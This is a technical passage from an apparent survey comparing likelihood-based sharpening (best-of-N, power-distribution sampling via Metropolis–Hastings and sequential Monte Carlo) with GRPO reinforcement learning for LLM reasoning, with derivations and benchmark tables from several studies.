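Their experiments used seven models: four from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. All seven were instruction-tuned models, so none is strictly a base model. The six main tasks were grade-school mathematics (GSM8k), competition mathematics (MATH), true-or-false logic puzzles (ProntoQA), and college biology, physics and chemistry questions. For each question, the researchers sampled up to 50 responses at temperature 1, each limited to 512 tokens, and kept the one with the highest total log-likelihood.

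This beat ordinary sampling for every pairing of model and task. It did not always beat greedy decoding, but every model improved on at least one task, and on every task at least one model improved. Most of the gain came within 10 or 20 draws, and in some cases accuracy fell as N grew. Huang and colleagues attribute this fall partly to weak models, whose likelihoods were a poor guide to correctness, and partly to the bias toward short responses, which led GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct to skip useful working on GSM8k.

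Two other self-rewards, average log-likelihood per token and majority voting, generally gave larger gains over greedy decoding. Majority voting scores a response by how often the model reaches the same final answer. It adds up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer, so it avoids the problem described earlier, in which a correct answer with 100 wordings loses to a wrong answer with one.

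The researchers also tested whether fine-tuning could build the benefit into the model. They kept the most likely of 50 responses to each prompt, trained the model on those, and sampled once from the tuned model at temperature 1.

| Model and task | Accuracy gain over the original model's greedy decoding | Gain in total log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini, MATH | 19.2% ± 2.4 | 48.3 |
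| Phi-3.5-Mini, ProntoQA | 12.5% ± 1.1 | 5.6 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 8.9% ± 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, GSM8k | 1.8% ± 0.6 | 1.5 |

These figures are favorable because Huang and colleagues chose pairings where best-of-N had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each training run. Even so, the tuned Phi model did not fully match best-of-N sampling, and Mistral took about 90 percent of its training to recover from an initial drop. The gain of 48 nats on MATH shows how far greedy decoding can fall short of the most likely text, though some of the gain may come from shorter responses.

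### Self-reward and the power distribution

Reinforcement learning on the self-reward leads exactly to a power distribution, if training reaches its optimum. For any reward $r$, the usual objective for a trained model $q$ on a fixed prompt is

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} .$$

The KL divergence measures how far $q$ has moved from the base model $p$. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes the move. Now define the tilted distribution, which reweights the base model by the exponential of the reward:

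$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} p(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(q) = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*) + \beta \log Z .$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so the best choice is to make the KL divergence zero by setting $q = q^*$. If the reward is the base model's own log-likelihood, then $e^{r(y)/\beta} = p(y)^{1/\beta}$, and the optimum is

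$$q^*(y) \propto p(y)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

This is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. A penalty of β = 1 gives α = 2, and β = 1/3 gives the α = 4 that Karan and Du used. As β goes to zero, all the probability moves to the most likely response. Huang and colleagues state this optimum, and Tomihari and Sato point out that it is the distribution Karan and Du sample from without training. *When are likely answers right?* derives it from the expected log-likelihood plus 1/α times the entropy of $q$, which differs from the objective above only by a constant factor.

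The result describes the optimum over all possible distributions. A training run may stop short of that optimum, and getting closer to it isn't always good. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) attribute the collapse of their likelihood-trained models to the optimum's preference for short responses. The result also requires the reward to come from a frozen copy of the base model. Many self-training methods instead reward the confidence of the model as it changes, or its agreement with its majority answer. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue that these methods also converge toward sharpening the initial distribution, and they found that accuracy tends to rise and then fall.

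### The optimum for a correctness reward

The same derivation applies to RLVR's reward of 1 or 0, but the tilt no longer depends on likelihood. Let $c$ be the base model's probability of giving a correct response. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give the normalizer as

$$Z = 1 - c + c\,e^{1/\beta}.$$

The optimum multiplies the probability of every correct response by $e^{1/\beta}/Z$ and that of every wrong response by $1/Z$. As *The Invisible Leash* (2025) notes, the factor is the same for all correct responses. If one correct solution was four times as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards.

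Suppose a right and a wrong response are equally likely under the base model. Raising the base distribution to any power keeps them equally likely, but a correctness reward with β = 1/3 makes the right one $e^3$ (about 20) times as likely as the wrong one. The table adds a less likely response of each kind and applies the same penalty to both rewards.

| Response | Base model | Self-reward, β = 1/3 (power, α = 4) | Correctness reward, β = 1/3 |
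|---|---|---|---|
| Right, common | 0.40 | 0.498 | 0.762 |
| Right, rare | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.191 |
| Wrong, common | 0.40 | 0.498 | 0.038 |
| Wrong, rare | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.009 |

The power distribution leaves accuracy at 50 percent and nearly eliminates the rare correct solution. The correctness reward raises accuracy to 95 percent and nearly doubles the rare solution's probability.

If we plot each response's log-likelihood after training against its log-likelihood before, a correctness reward puts the responses on two parallel lines of slope 1, with the line for correct responses 1/β above the line for incorrect ones. A power distribution would put them all on a single line.

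The two coincide in special cases. If a prompt has only two possible responses and the right one is already more likely, any shift toward it is some power of the base distribution. But the exponent varies from prompt to prompt, so even here no single exponent works for every prompt. With β = 1/3, a right answer that starts at probability 0.6 requires α = 8.4, and one that starts at 0.9 requires α = 2.4.

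Training can combine the two effects, for example by applying a correctness reward to an already sharpened model. The optimum is then proportional to $p(y)^\alpha e^{r(y)/\beta}$. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) separates the contributions using log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

$$\text{log-odds after} = \alpha \cdot \text{log-odds before} + h + \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

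The term $h$ depends on how concentrated the right and wrong responses are. The probabilities within each group are rescaled to sum to one, raised to the power α and summed, and $h$ is the logarithm of the right group's sum divided by the wrong group's. In the example of a correct answer with 100 wordings and a total probability of 0.9, the log-odds start at 2.2. At α = 4, multiplying by the exponent gives 8.8, but adding $h$, which is −13.8, lowers the log-odds to −5.0. To make the right answer more likely than the wrong one again, the correctness reward would have to contribute more than 5, which requires a β below 0.2.

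All of this assumes a KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without one, variety among correct answers does not affect the score. The objective then has many optima, and the details of training determine which one a model approaches. A model trained this way may still concentrate on a few solutions, though the reward does not require it.

### When sharpening raises accuracy

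A short calculation shows how raising α changes any measurable feature of the responses, such as their length or correctness. Write $f(y)$ for the feature. The derivative of $\log p_\alpha(y)$ with respect to α is $\log p(y)$ minus its average under $p_\alpha$. Responses with above-average log-likelihood therefore gain probability and the others lose it, which gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[f(y)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\big(f(y), \log p(y)\big).$$

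*When are likely answers right?* states this identity, as do Tomihari and Sato. If the feature is log-likelihood, the covariance is a variance, so sharpening never lowers the expected log-likelihood. If longer responses tend to be less likely, sharpening shortens the average response.

For correctness, $f$ is 1 or 0, and the covariance becomes

$$c_\alpha (1 - c_\alpha)\,\big(L_{\text{right}} - L_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

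where $c_\alpha$ is the accuracy at exponent α, and the two *L*s are the average log-likelihoods of right and wrong responses under $p_\alpha$. Sharpening a little more improves accuracy on a prompt exactly when its right responses are, on average, likelier than its wrong ones. The gain is slow if the model is almost always right or almost always wrong. With a correctness reward, accuracy at the optimum grows at the rate $c(1-c)$ as 1/β increases, which is never negative.

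Testing whether likelihood is a useful self-reward requires comparing responses to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues support their choice of self-reward with histograms showing higher log-likelihoods for correct responses than for wrong ones, but the histograms pool responses to many prompts. Easy questions could produce that pattern by having answers that are both likely and correct, even if likelihood were useless for choosing among answers to any one question. Their best-of-N results are better evidence because they involve choosing among responses to the same question. *When are likely answers right?* measured the correlation between likelihood and correctness within each prompt and found that it centers on zero on most benchmarks.

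The sign of the covariance can also change as α grows, so an improvement at a low exponent doesn't guarantee further improvement at a higher one. Suppose a model has four correct responses with probability 0.15 each, one wrong response with probability 0.2, and a thousand nonsensical ones that share the remaining 0.2. Ordinary sampling is right 60 percent of the time. At α = 2, accuracy rises to 69 percent because the nonsensical responses lose almost all their probability. But the most likely response is wrong, so accuracy falls to 56 percent at α = 4 and 29 percent at α = 8.

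Tomihari and Sato checked the identity on MATH500 with made-up rewards whose correlation with likelihood ranged from positive to negative. The change in reward from power sampling grew roughly in line with the covariance. Because the identity is exact, this mainly confirms that their approximate sampler moves responses in the predicted direction. They also ran the sampler on a network with random weights, whose likelihoods contain no information about mathematics. Power sampling raised the network's average log-likelihood per token from −13.4 to −12.4, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

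## Experiments comparing Markov chain sampling from base models with reinforcement learning

Karan and Du measured how much accuracy they could get from the information about mathematics in a trained network's likelihoods. They reasoned that if reinforcement learning only sharpens a base model, sampling from an explicitly sharpened distribution should reach similar scores without any training. They used the power distribution with α = 4 as the sampling target and compared the results with GRPO. Later groups reproduced a smaller gain on competition mathematics, but the gain on science questions mostly disappeared.

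### The sampler step by step

Metropolis–Hastings (MH) is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. It starts from one response, proposes a changed version, and accepts or rejects the change by a probability ratio. If it runs for long enough, it visits each response as often as the target distribution requires. It needs only the relative weights of responses, not the normalizer $Z_\alpha$. Karan and Du apply the method while the response is still growing:

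1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, drawing each from the base model at temperature 1/4.
2. Pick a cut point uniformly at random anywhere in the response so far, including the earlier blocks.
3. Keep the text before the cut and regenerate everything from there to the current end, again at temperature 1/4.
4. Accept the new ending with the probability given below, or else keep the old one.
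5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then add the next block. Stop when the response ends or reaches 3,072 tokens, which is 16 blocks.

The sampler works in blocks, so each round starts from text that earlier rounds have already improved. This takes less computation than revising complete responses from the beginning.

Write $c$ for the text before the cut, $u$ for the old ending and $u'$ for the new one. Let $r$ be the distribution that per-token temperature 1/4 produces. The acceptance probability is

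$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(u' \mid c)^\alpha}{p(u \mid c)^\alpha} \cdot \frac{r(u \mid c)}{r(u' \mid c)}\right\}.$$

The first fraction compares the probabilities of the two endings under the power distribution. The second corrects for the proposal method producing some endings more often than others.

Suppose the old ending has a log-likelihood of −20 under the base model and −8 at temperature 1/4, while the new one has −21 and −11. The new ending's log-likelihood under the base model is lower by 1, which the exponent of 4 turns into a factor of $e^{-4}$, or 0.018. The proposal method is also less likely to produce the new ending, by 3 nats, so the second fraction is $e^{3}$, or 20.1. The product is $e^{-1}$, so the sampler switches to the new ending with a probability of about 0.37.

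Because the proposal temperature is exactly 1/α, the powered probabilities cancel and only the per-step normalizers $z_t$ remain:

$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\prod_t z_t(u')}{\prod_t z_t(u)}\right\}.$$

The decision to accept or reject therefore depends only on how uncertain the base model was along each ending. This removes the extra weight that per-token temperature gives to uncertain steps.

The earlier three-response example, with α = 2, shows why this leaves the power distribution unchanged. Suppose each proposal redraws the whole response. A move from *ba* to *ab* doubles the product of normalizers, so the sampler always accepts it, but it accepts the reverse move half the time. If the chain is at *ab* with probability 0.553 and at *ba* with probability 0.224, it moves from *ab* to *ba* at a rate of 0.553 × 0.309 × 0.5 and from *ba* to *ab* at a rate of 0.224 × 0.382. Both rates are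 about 0.085, so these moves leave the two probabilities unchanged.

With zero MH steps, the procedure is sampling at temperature 1/4, so the difference between the low-temperature and power-sampling scores measures what the MH steps add. On MATH500, Karan and Du found that two steps per block improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points over none, and that going from two to ten added at most another 3 to 4. Beyond ten, accuracy stayed roughly flat. Accuracy can level off before the chain reaches its target, and Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, 2026) argue that at large α the chain behaves more like a search for likelier text.

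### What the sampler costs

A proposal made when the text has $n$ tokens regenerates $n/2$ of them on average. Summing over blocks, Karan and Du estimate that a response of length $T$, with blocks of $B$ tokens and $N$ steps per block, requires $NT/(4B)$ times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. With $N = 10$, $B = 192$ and their average length of 679 tokens, this multiple is 8.84. The estimate omits some smaller terms, and the formula in *Power-SMC*, which includes them, gives about 12 for the same settings. Under both formulas the multiple grows with length, so a response of 3,072 tokens requires at least 40 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

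Running times are longer than token counts suggest, because each proposal has to wait for the decision on the previous one. *Power-SMC* reports that the MH sampler took 16 to 28 times as long as ordinary sampling on MATH500. Ji and colleagues measured an average of 2.5 minutes per problem for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Karan and Du compare the compute needed to run their sampler over a dataset with that of one pass of GRPO training with eight responses per problem. That comparison is fair for a single benchmark, but the sampler needs the extra compute for every new answer, whereas training is done once.

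### Karan and Du's results

The experiments covered three models, and each score comes from one final response per problem. The GRPO scores are for the same models after training on the MATH training problems.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Temperature 1/4 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
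| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Temperature 1/4 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Plain sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| | Temperature 1/4 | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO scored 28.9 points higher than plain sampling, and power sampling scored 25.2 points higher, or 87 percent of GRPO's gain. Sampling at temperature 1/4 alone achieved 67 percent of that gain. Compared with this low-temperature sampling, GRPO gained 9.5 points and power sampling 5.8, or 61 percent as much. For Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling achieved 86 percent of GRPO's gain over plain sampling and 70 percent of its gain over low-temperature sampling.

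The right baseline depends on the question. Low temperature is also a kind of sharpening, so the 87 percent is the right figure for how much of GRPO's advantage can be reproduced by sharpening of any kind on this test. The 61 percent measures what the sampler, which needs much more compute, adds to low temperature, which needs no more than plain sampling. The low-temperature baseline is also more reliable. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, Karan and Du report 49.8 percent for plain sampling, Zhou and colleagues 35.9 and Talwar and colleagues 39.0, yet all three groups found between 62 and 64 percent at temperature 1/4. Plain sampling from a base model seems to be very sensitive to details such as the prompt and how the grader finds the answer. A lower plain score also makes the sampler look better. With a baseline of 35.9, the 86 percent would become 91.

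Some of the differences in the table are small. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling and GRPO differ by two questions out of 198 on GPQA, and power sampling leads by six problems out of 164 on HumanEval.

Karan and Du also ran AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests for which a language model judges whether a response beats one from GPT-4-turbo. No program can check such responses, so the test shows whether power sampling works on tasks without verifiable answers. Power sampling beat GRPO for all three models. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it scored 8.6 percent and GRPO scored 7.6 percent. But for the Phi model, low-temperature sampling did slightly better than both.

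### How fair the comparison with GRPO is

The GRPO models were trained only on mathematics, so MATH500 is the only benchmark that tests them on what they learned, and there GRPO scored higher than power sampling with both Qwen models. On HumanEval, power sampling beat models that had never been rewarded for working code. Those results are good evidence that the sampler is useful across domains, which was one of Karan and Du's points, but they don't show how it would compare with reinforcement learning on programming. The advantage outside mathematics also depends on the model. Ji and colleagues ran the MH sampler on DeepSeek-Math-7B and got 47.0 percent on HumanEval, while the version trained with GRPO on mathematics reached 52.4 percent.

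The Phi results show the largest differences but are the least informative. They compare sampling with only one more stage of training for a model that was already instruction-tuned, and that stage mostly failed. GRPO trained the model on math but raised its MATH500 score by only 0.6 points, and it lowered the HumanEval score from 21.3 to 13.4. In one published example, the task is to keep the strings that start with a given prefix, but the GRPO model's code checks for the prefix written twice. Karan and Du say they chose settings that avoided unstable training and led to improvement, but the sampling method's 59.8-point lead over this model on HumanEval mainly reflects how badly the training went.

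The untrained model's HumanEval score is also doubtful. Plain sampling from Phi scored 21.3 percent in Karan and Du's experiment, 40.5 in Zhou and colleagues' and 51.8 in *Power-SMC*. This spread suggests that much of the score depends on whether the test program can extract the code from the response. A sampler that made the format more regular would then raise the score by many points even if the programs were no better.

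Even if the comparison were perfect, similar accuracy would not establish the exact-power claim, because two methods can both score 75 percent while solving different problems or giving different responses to the same problems.

### Reruns by other groups

Several later papers reprint Karan and Du's figures beside their own, and these repeated figures are not independent measurements. Ji and colleagues list the same scores for both Qwen models, and *Power-SMC* lists the same MATH500 scores for all three models. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) states that it takes its baseline scores from earlier papers.

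Zhou and colleagues reran the original sampler, which chooses its cuts uniformly, to compare it with their improved version, which cuts at uncertain tokens. They averaged eight runs per benchmark. The table gives the improvement over low-temperature sampling in percentage points.

| Model | MATH500: Karan and Du | MATH500: Zhou | HumanEval: Karan and Du | HumanEval: Zhou | GPQA: Karan and Du | GPQA: Zhou |
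|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.8 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.8 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 3.0 | 3.8 | 14.7 | 2.7 | 7.1 | −0.7 |

The mathematics result holds, though the gains are somewhat smaller for the Qwen models. The programming gains shrink to 2.5–4 points, and the science gains disappear. Zhou and colleagues used slightly different settings, with α = 5 on HumanEval and twice the block size and length limit on GPQA. They did not train their own GRPO models. Measured against Karan and Du's GRPO score of 78.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rerun recovers 47 percent of GRPO's gain over low-temperature sampling, compared with 61 percent in the original experiment.

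Tests on other models also found modest gains. Zhou and colleagues measured gains over low temperature on MATH500 of 2.2 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 2.3 for Phi-4-mini-instruct. Ji and colleagues found a gain of 5.6 points for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, but on GPQA the sampler scored 3.1 points below low temperature. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, the sampler raised the MATH500 score from 36.2 percent with plain sampling to 42.4, while the GRPO version reached 49.2. The sampler thus achieved 48 percent of GRPO's gain over plain sampling, and the share is similar when measured from low temperature, which scored 36.6. *Power-SMC* reports a 2.2-point gain over low temperature on MATH500 for Qwen3-4B, a model already tuned for reasoning. On HumanEval, the same model did slightly worse with the MH sampler than with plain sampling.

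### Zhang and colleagues' test against longer training

In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues published a test in which power sampling recovered much less. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO themselves. The training problems came from DAPO-Math-17k, a collection of mathematics problems, after they had removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 AIME exams. They ran the MH sampler on the base models with α = 4, 16 blocks and ten steps per block, and averaged the results over eight runs. Every method had a limit of 8,192 output tokens. Ordinary sampling used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

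| Benchmark | Model | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
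| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered 18, 19 and 27 percent of the GRPO gain for the three models. On AIME it gave no consistent gain. It clearly improved on ordinary sampling only for the 4B model on the 2025 exam, where it scored about the same as greedy decoding. Individual AIME scores are noisy, since each exam is small and greedy decoding ran only once. But on the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the 4B model scored 10.0 percent with either sampling method.

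The sampler also damaged some long responses. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 percent. The acceptance formula may explain why. Once a text has begun to repeat itself, the base model is nearly certain of each next token, so the per-step normalizers are close to 1. A proposal that replaces the repetition with new reasoning includes steps where the model is less certain, which lowers its product of normalizers, so the sampler will usually reject it.

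Zhou and colleagues' results on the 2026 AIME are a little more favorable. Over 64 runs, the original sampler raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 6.4 percent at low temperature to 9.5 percent, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 5.7 to 8.2 percent. Each gain amounts to about one problem at most. The improved sampler scored higher than the original, but its results did not differ significantly from those at low temperature for either of the two models tested.

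### Why the recovered share fell from 87 percent to about 20

Most of the drop comes from the baseline temperature. Zhou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both ran the MH sampler on Qwen3-8B-Base and got similar MATH500 scores, 79.5 and 78.5 percent. But Zhou and colleagues' plain sampling baseline, at temperature 1, scored 58.5 percent, whereas Zhang and colleagues' baseline, at temperature 0.6 with top-p, scored 76.0. Using 58.5 as the baseline in Zhang and colleagues' calculation raises the share of reinforcement learning's gain that the sampler appears to recover from 19 percent to about 65, even though the sampler's accuracy is unchanged. The higher figure is rough because it combines two studies with different length limits.

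The choice of baseline explains only part of the difference, because Karan and Du's sampler still recovered 61 and 70 percent of GRPO's gain for the two Qwen models when both were measured against low-temperature sampling. The rest of the difference on MATH500 comes mainly from the sampler's gain, which was 5.8 and 7.8 points in Karan and Du's experiments but 2.4 to 3.5 in Zhang and colleagues'. GRPO's gains were closer together, at 9.5 and 11.2 points in the first set of experiments and about 13 in the second. Even if GRPO had gained only 9.5 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the sampler would have recovered no more than 37 percent of that gain.

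Newer base models may leave less room for the sampler to improve results. Zhou and colleagues found a gain of only 2.2 points for Qwen3-8B-Base with the original 192-token blocks, so the longer blocks in Zhang and colleagues' test are probably not the main cause. Dividing 8,192 tokens into 16 equal blocks gives blocks of 512 tokens, so a response of about 680 tokens would go through 20 proposals instead of 40. However, Karan and Du's curve suggests that halving the number of steps lowers the score by only a point or two.

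Length matters more on AIME, where the 4B base model's ordinary responses averaged 3,248 tokens. If a response of that length chooses the wrong approach in its first 50 tokens, a uniformly random cut will fall early enough to undo the choice only about 1.5 percent of the time. For a simplified model of reasoning, Zhou and colleagues prove that the number of steps the original sampler needs grows with the length of the text divided by the position of the first real decision. Ten steps per block may be plenty for a short algebra problem but far too few for a long competition solution.

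The reinforcement learning also differed in how much it lengthened responses. Karan and Du's GRPO model averaged 671 tokens on MATH500, compared with the base model's 600, so training had barely changed how it worked through a problem. During Zhang and colleagues' training of the 4B model, the median response grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens, and the share of responses without a valid answer fell from 41 to 3 percent. On AIME, the trained model wrote about 6,500 tokens per response. The original experiments' 3,072-token limit would cut off most responses of that length before the answer. In the newer test, the sampler could generate long responses, but it left more problems unanswered than ordinary sampling did.

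The original GRPO gains may also have been unusually easy to match. Karan and Du took their GRPO implementation from a study of spurious rewards. According to Talwar and colleagues, that study improved mathematical reasoning even with rewards that were weakly or negatively correlated with correctness. If such rewards still produce a gain, the gain may owe little to learning which answers are right, and a method that uses only the base model's likelihoods is more likely to reproduce it. In the slides for their later talk at the 2026 ICLR conference, Karan and Du describe the sampler as "on par with RL" and add in a footnote that the dominance of sharpening "can depend on the setting".

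Ji and colleagues tried the sampler on a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B already trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. It raised MATH500 accuracy from 49.2 to 49.4 percent, compared with a gain of 6.2 points on the version without GRPO training. They take this as a sign that GRPO had already done much of the sharpening. The result fits that view, but GRPO could also have fixed the same errors in another way, for instance by making correct answers more likely regardless of how the base model ranked them.

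## Faster approximate samplers for power and reward-tilted distributions

The MH sampler is slow mainly because its steps run one after another. A GPU generating one response at a time spends most of its time loading the model's weights and leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. Some faster samplers use this idle capacity to generate many pieces of text at once, while others skip revisions that are unlikely to change anything. Most target the power distribution, and some add an outside reward to the model's likelihood.

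### Estimating the lookahead factor from trial continuations

Sampling from the power distribution one token at a time requires the lookahead factor of every candidate token. Ji and colleagues estimate this factor by generating $M$ trial continuations $u_1, \dots, u_M$ from the base model after each candidate $s$ and averaging their powered probabilities:

$$\hat\zeta_t(s) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(u_m \mid y_{<t}, s)^{\alpha-1}.$$

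They illustrate the effect with a toy model that has to add 2 and 2. It starts with "plan" with probability 0.4 and "guess" with probability 0.6. Planning leads to the right answer 95 percent of the time and guessing 55 percent. At α = 4, the lookahead factor is 0.95⁴ + 0.05⁴ = 0.81 for "plan" and 0.55⁴ + 0.45⁴ = 0.13 for "guess". Sampling at temperature 1/4 leaves out these factors and produces "plan" 16 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent under the power distribution. Accuracy is 71 percent with ordinary sampling, 74 percent at temperature 1/4 and 86 percent under the power distribution.

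Each estimate is correct on average, but the sampler divides by a sum of estimates to get probabilities. This makes the probabilities biased, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. Ji and colleagues reduce the bias with the jackknife, a standard correction. It recomputes the probabilities $M$ times, leaving out one trial continuation each time, then takes $M$ times the original result minus $M-1$ times the average of the recomputed ones. The bias then shrinks in proportion to 1/$M$² instead of 1/$M$. In their experiments, leaving out the correction lowered scores by 4.29 percent on average.

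The correction does not remove the noise from having few trials. Suppose two long trial continuations have log-likelihoods of −40 and −45. At α = 4, the first contributes $e^{15}$ times as much to the average as the second, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the most likely continuation sampled.

Running trials before every token would take too long, so the experiments used blocks of 192 tokens:

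1. Draw several candidate blocks from the base model and keep the eight likeliest.
2. Generate eight trial continuations of each candidate, up to a fixed length.
3. Weight each candidate by its probability to the power α times its estimated lookahead factor, with the jackknife correction.
4. Draw one candidate according to these weights, append it and repeat. The last block needs no lookahead.

The block version departs from the power distribution in two ways that the jackknife cannot correct. First, it cuts the trials short, so it ignores everything after the cutoff. Second, its weights are too sharp. The base model already draws high-probability blocks more often, so the correct weight would use the power α − 1, and the published rule sharpens each block by roughly one extra power.

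Eight candidates with eight trials each make 64 trial continuations per block. If the trials are as long as the block, the sampler generates at least 64 tokens for every token it keeps, several times more than the MH sampler does for a typical MATH500 response. It is still faster than the MH sampler because the trials run in parallel. On MATH500, the average time per problem fell from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 4.1 minutes to 0.36 with Qwen2.5-32B. The smallest speedup was about 2.5 times, from 0.63 minutes to 0.25 with DeepSeek-Math-7B on GPQA, so the advertised speedup of more than ten times is near the top of the range.

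On MATH500, the new sampler scored within a point of the MH sampler for both 7B Qwen models and 4 points higher for DeepSeek-Math-7B. The largest difference was on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-32B, where the new sampler scored 79.3 percent and the MH sampler 56.7 percent. Both samplers target the same distribution, so given the size of this gap, at least one was probably not sampling from it accurately. Accuracy was highest at exponents of 4 to 5 and lower at 8.

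### Weighted particles

Sequential Monte Carlo avoids trial continuations by growing many partial responses, called particles, in parallel. Each particle has a weight that corrects for the difference between how likely the sampler was to choose its tokens and how likely they are under the target distribution. From time to time the sampler copies particles with high weights and drops those with low weights.

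*Power-SMC* applies this method to the power distribution. After $t$ tokens, the target gives a partial response a weight of $p(y_{1:t})^\alpha$, so the next token should multiply the weight by its own probability to the power α. But the sampler draws that token from some proposal distribution $q$, and tokens that $q$ favors turn up too often. Dividing by $q$ corrects for this, which gives the weight update

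$$w_t = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})^\alpha}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

With enough particles, any proposal $q$ works if it gives every possible token some probability, but the choice of $q$ affects how noisy the weights are. The average of $w_t$ over draws from $q$ is always $\sum_v p(v)^\alpha$, the per-step normalizer $z_t$. The average of $w_t^2$ is $\sum_v p(v)^{2\alpha}/q(v)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at least $z_t^2$, and it equals $z_t^2$ only if $q$ is proportional to $p^\alpha$. That proposal samples each token at temperature $1/\alpha$ and gives every token the same weight, $z_t$, so the choice of token adds no variance.

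For example, suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and α = 2. If the sampler draws from the unmodified model, the weight is 0.8 if it draws the first token and 0.2 if it draws the second. If it samples at temperature 1/2, the weight is 0.68 for either token.

The weights still differ between particles because $z_t$ depends on the preceding text. A particle's log-weight is (1 − α) times the sum of the Rényi entropies of its next-token distributions, so particles with many uncertain steps lose weight. This removes the extra probability that per-token temperature gives to sequences with uncertain steps.

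In the earlier three-response example with α = 2, suppose the sampler runs two particles, the first starting with *a* and the second with *b*. Both have a weight of 0.44² + 0.56² = 0.507, because their first tokens were drawn from the same distribution. The token after *a* is certain, so the first particle's weight stays at 0.507. For the second particle, the sampler draws from two equally likely tokens at temperature 1/2, which halves the particle's weight to 0.254. The normalized weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If the sampler resamples now, it makes an average of 1.33 copies of *ab* and 0.67 of the other response. If it stops, it returns *ab* with probability 2/3.

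The two particles may also start with the same token, and then the weights cannot change the first token. Averaged over all starts, two particles produce *ab* with probability 0.46. A single particle is equivalent to low-temperature sampling and produces *ab* with probability 0.38. The probability of *ab* under the power distribution is 0.55, and using more particles brings the result closer to that value.

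*Power-SMC* uses 64 particles and α = 4. Every 64 tokens it computes the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared normalized weights. It is 64 if all the weights are equal and 1 if one particle has all the weight. The sampler resamples when the effective sample size falls below 32. It returns one response drawn according to the final weights.

Applying the full exponent from the start makes a few particles dominate early. The sampler therefore raises the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. At each increase, it multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of its text so far, raised to the power of the increase, which keeps the final target the same. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the gradual increase raised the effective sample size at the first check from 14.5 to 27.5 and accuracy from 74.0 to 76.2 percent. Turning off resampling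 lowered accuracy to 72.6 percent, and resampling at every check gave 75.2 percent. These comparisons used the same problems as the main result, so the score for the best settings is biased slightly upward.

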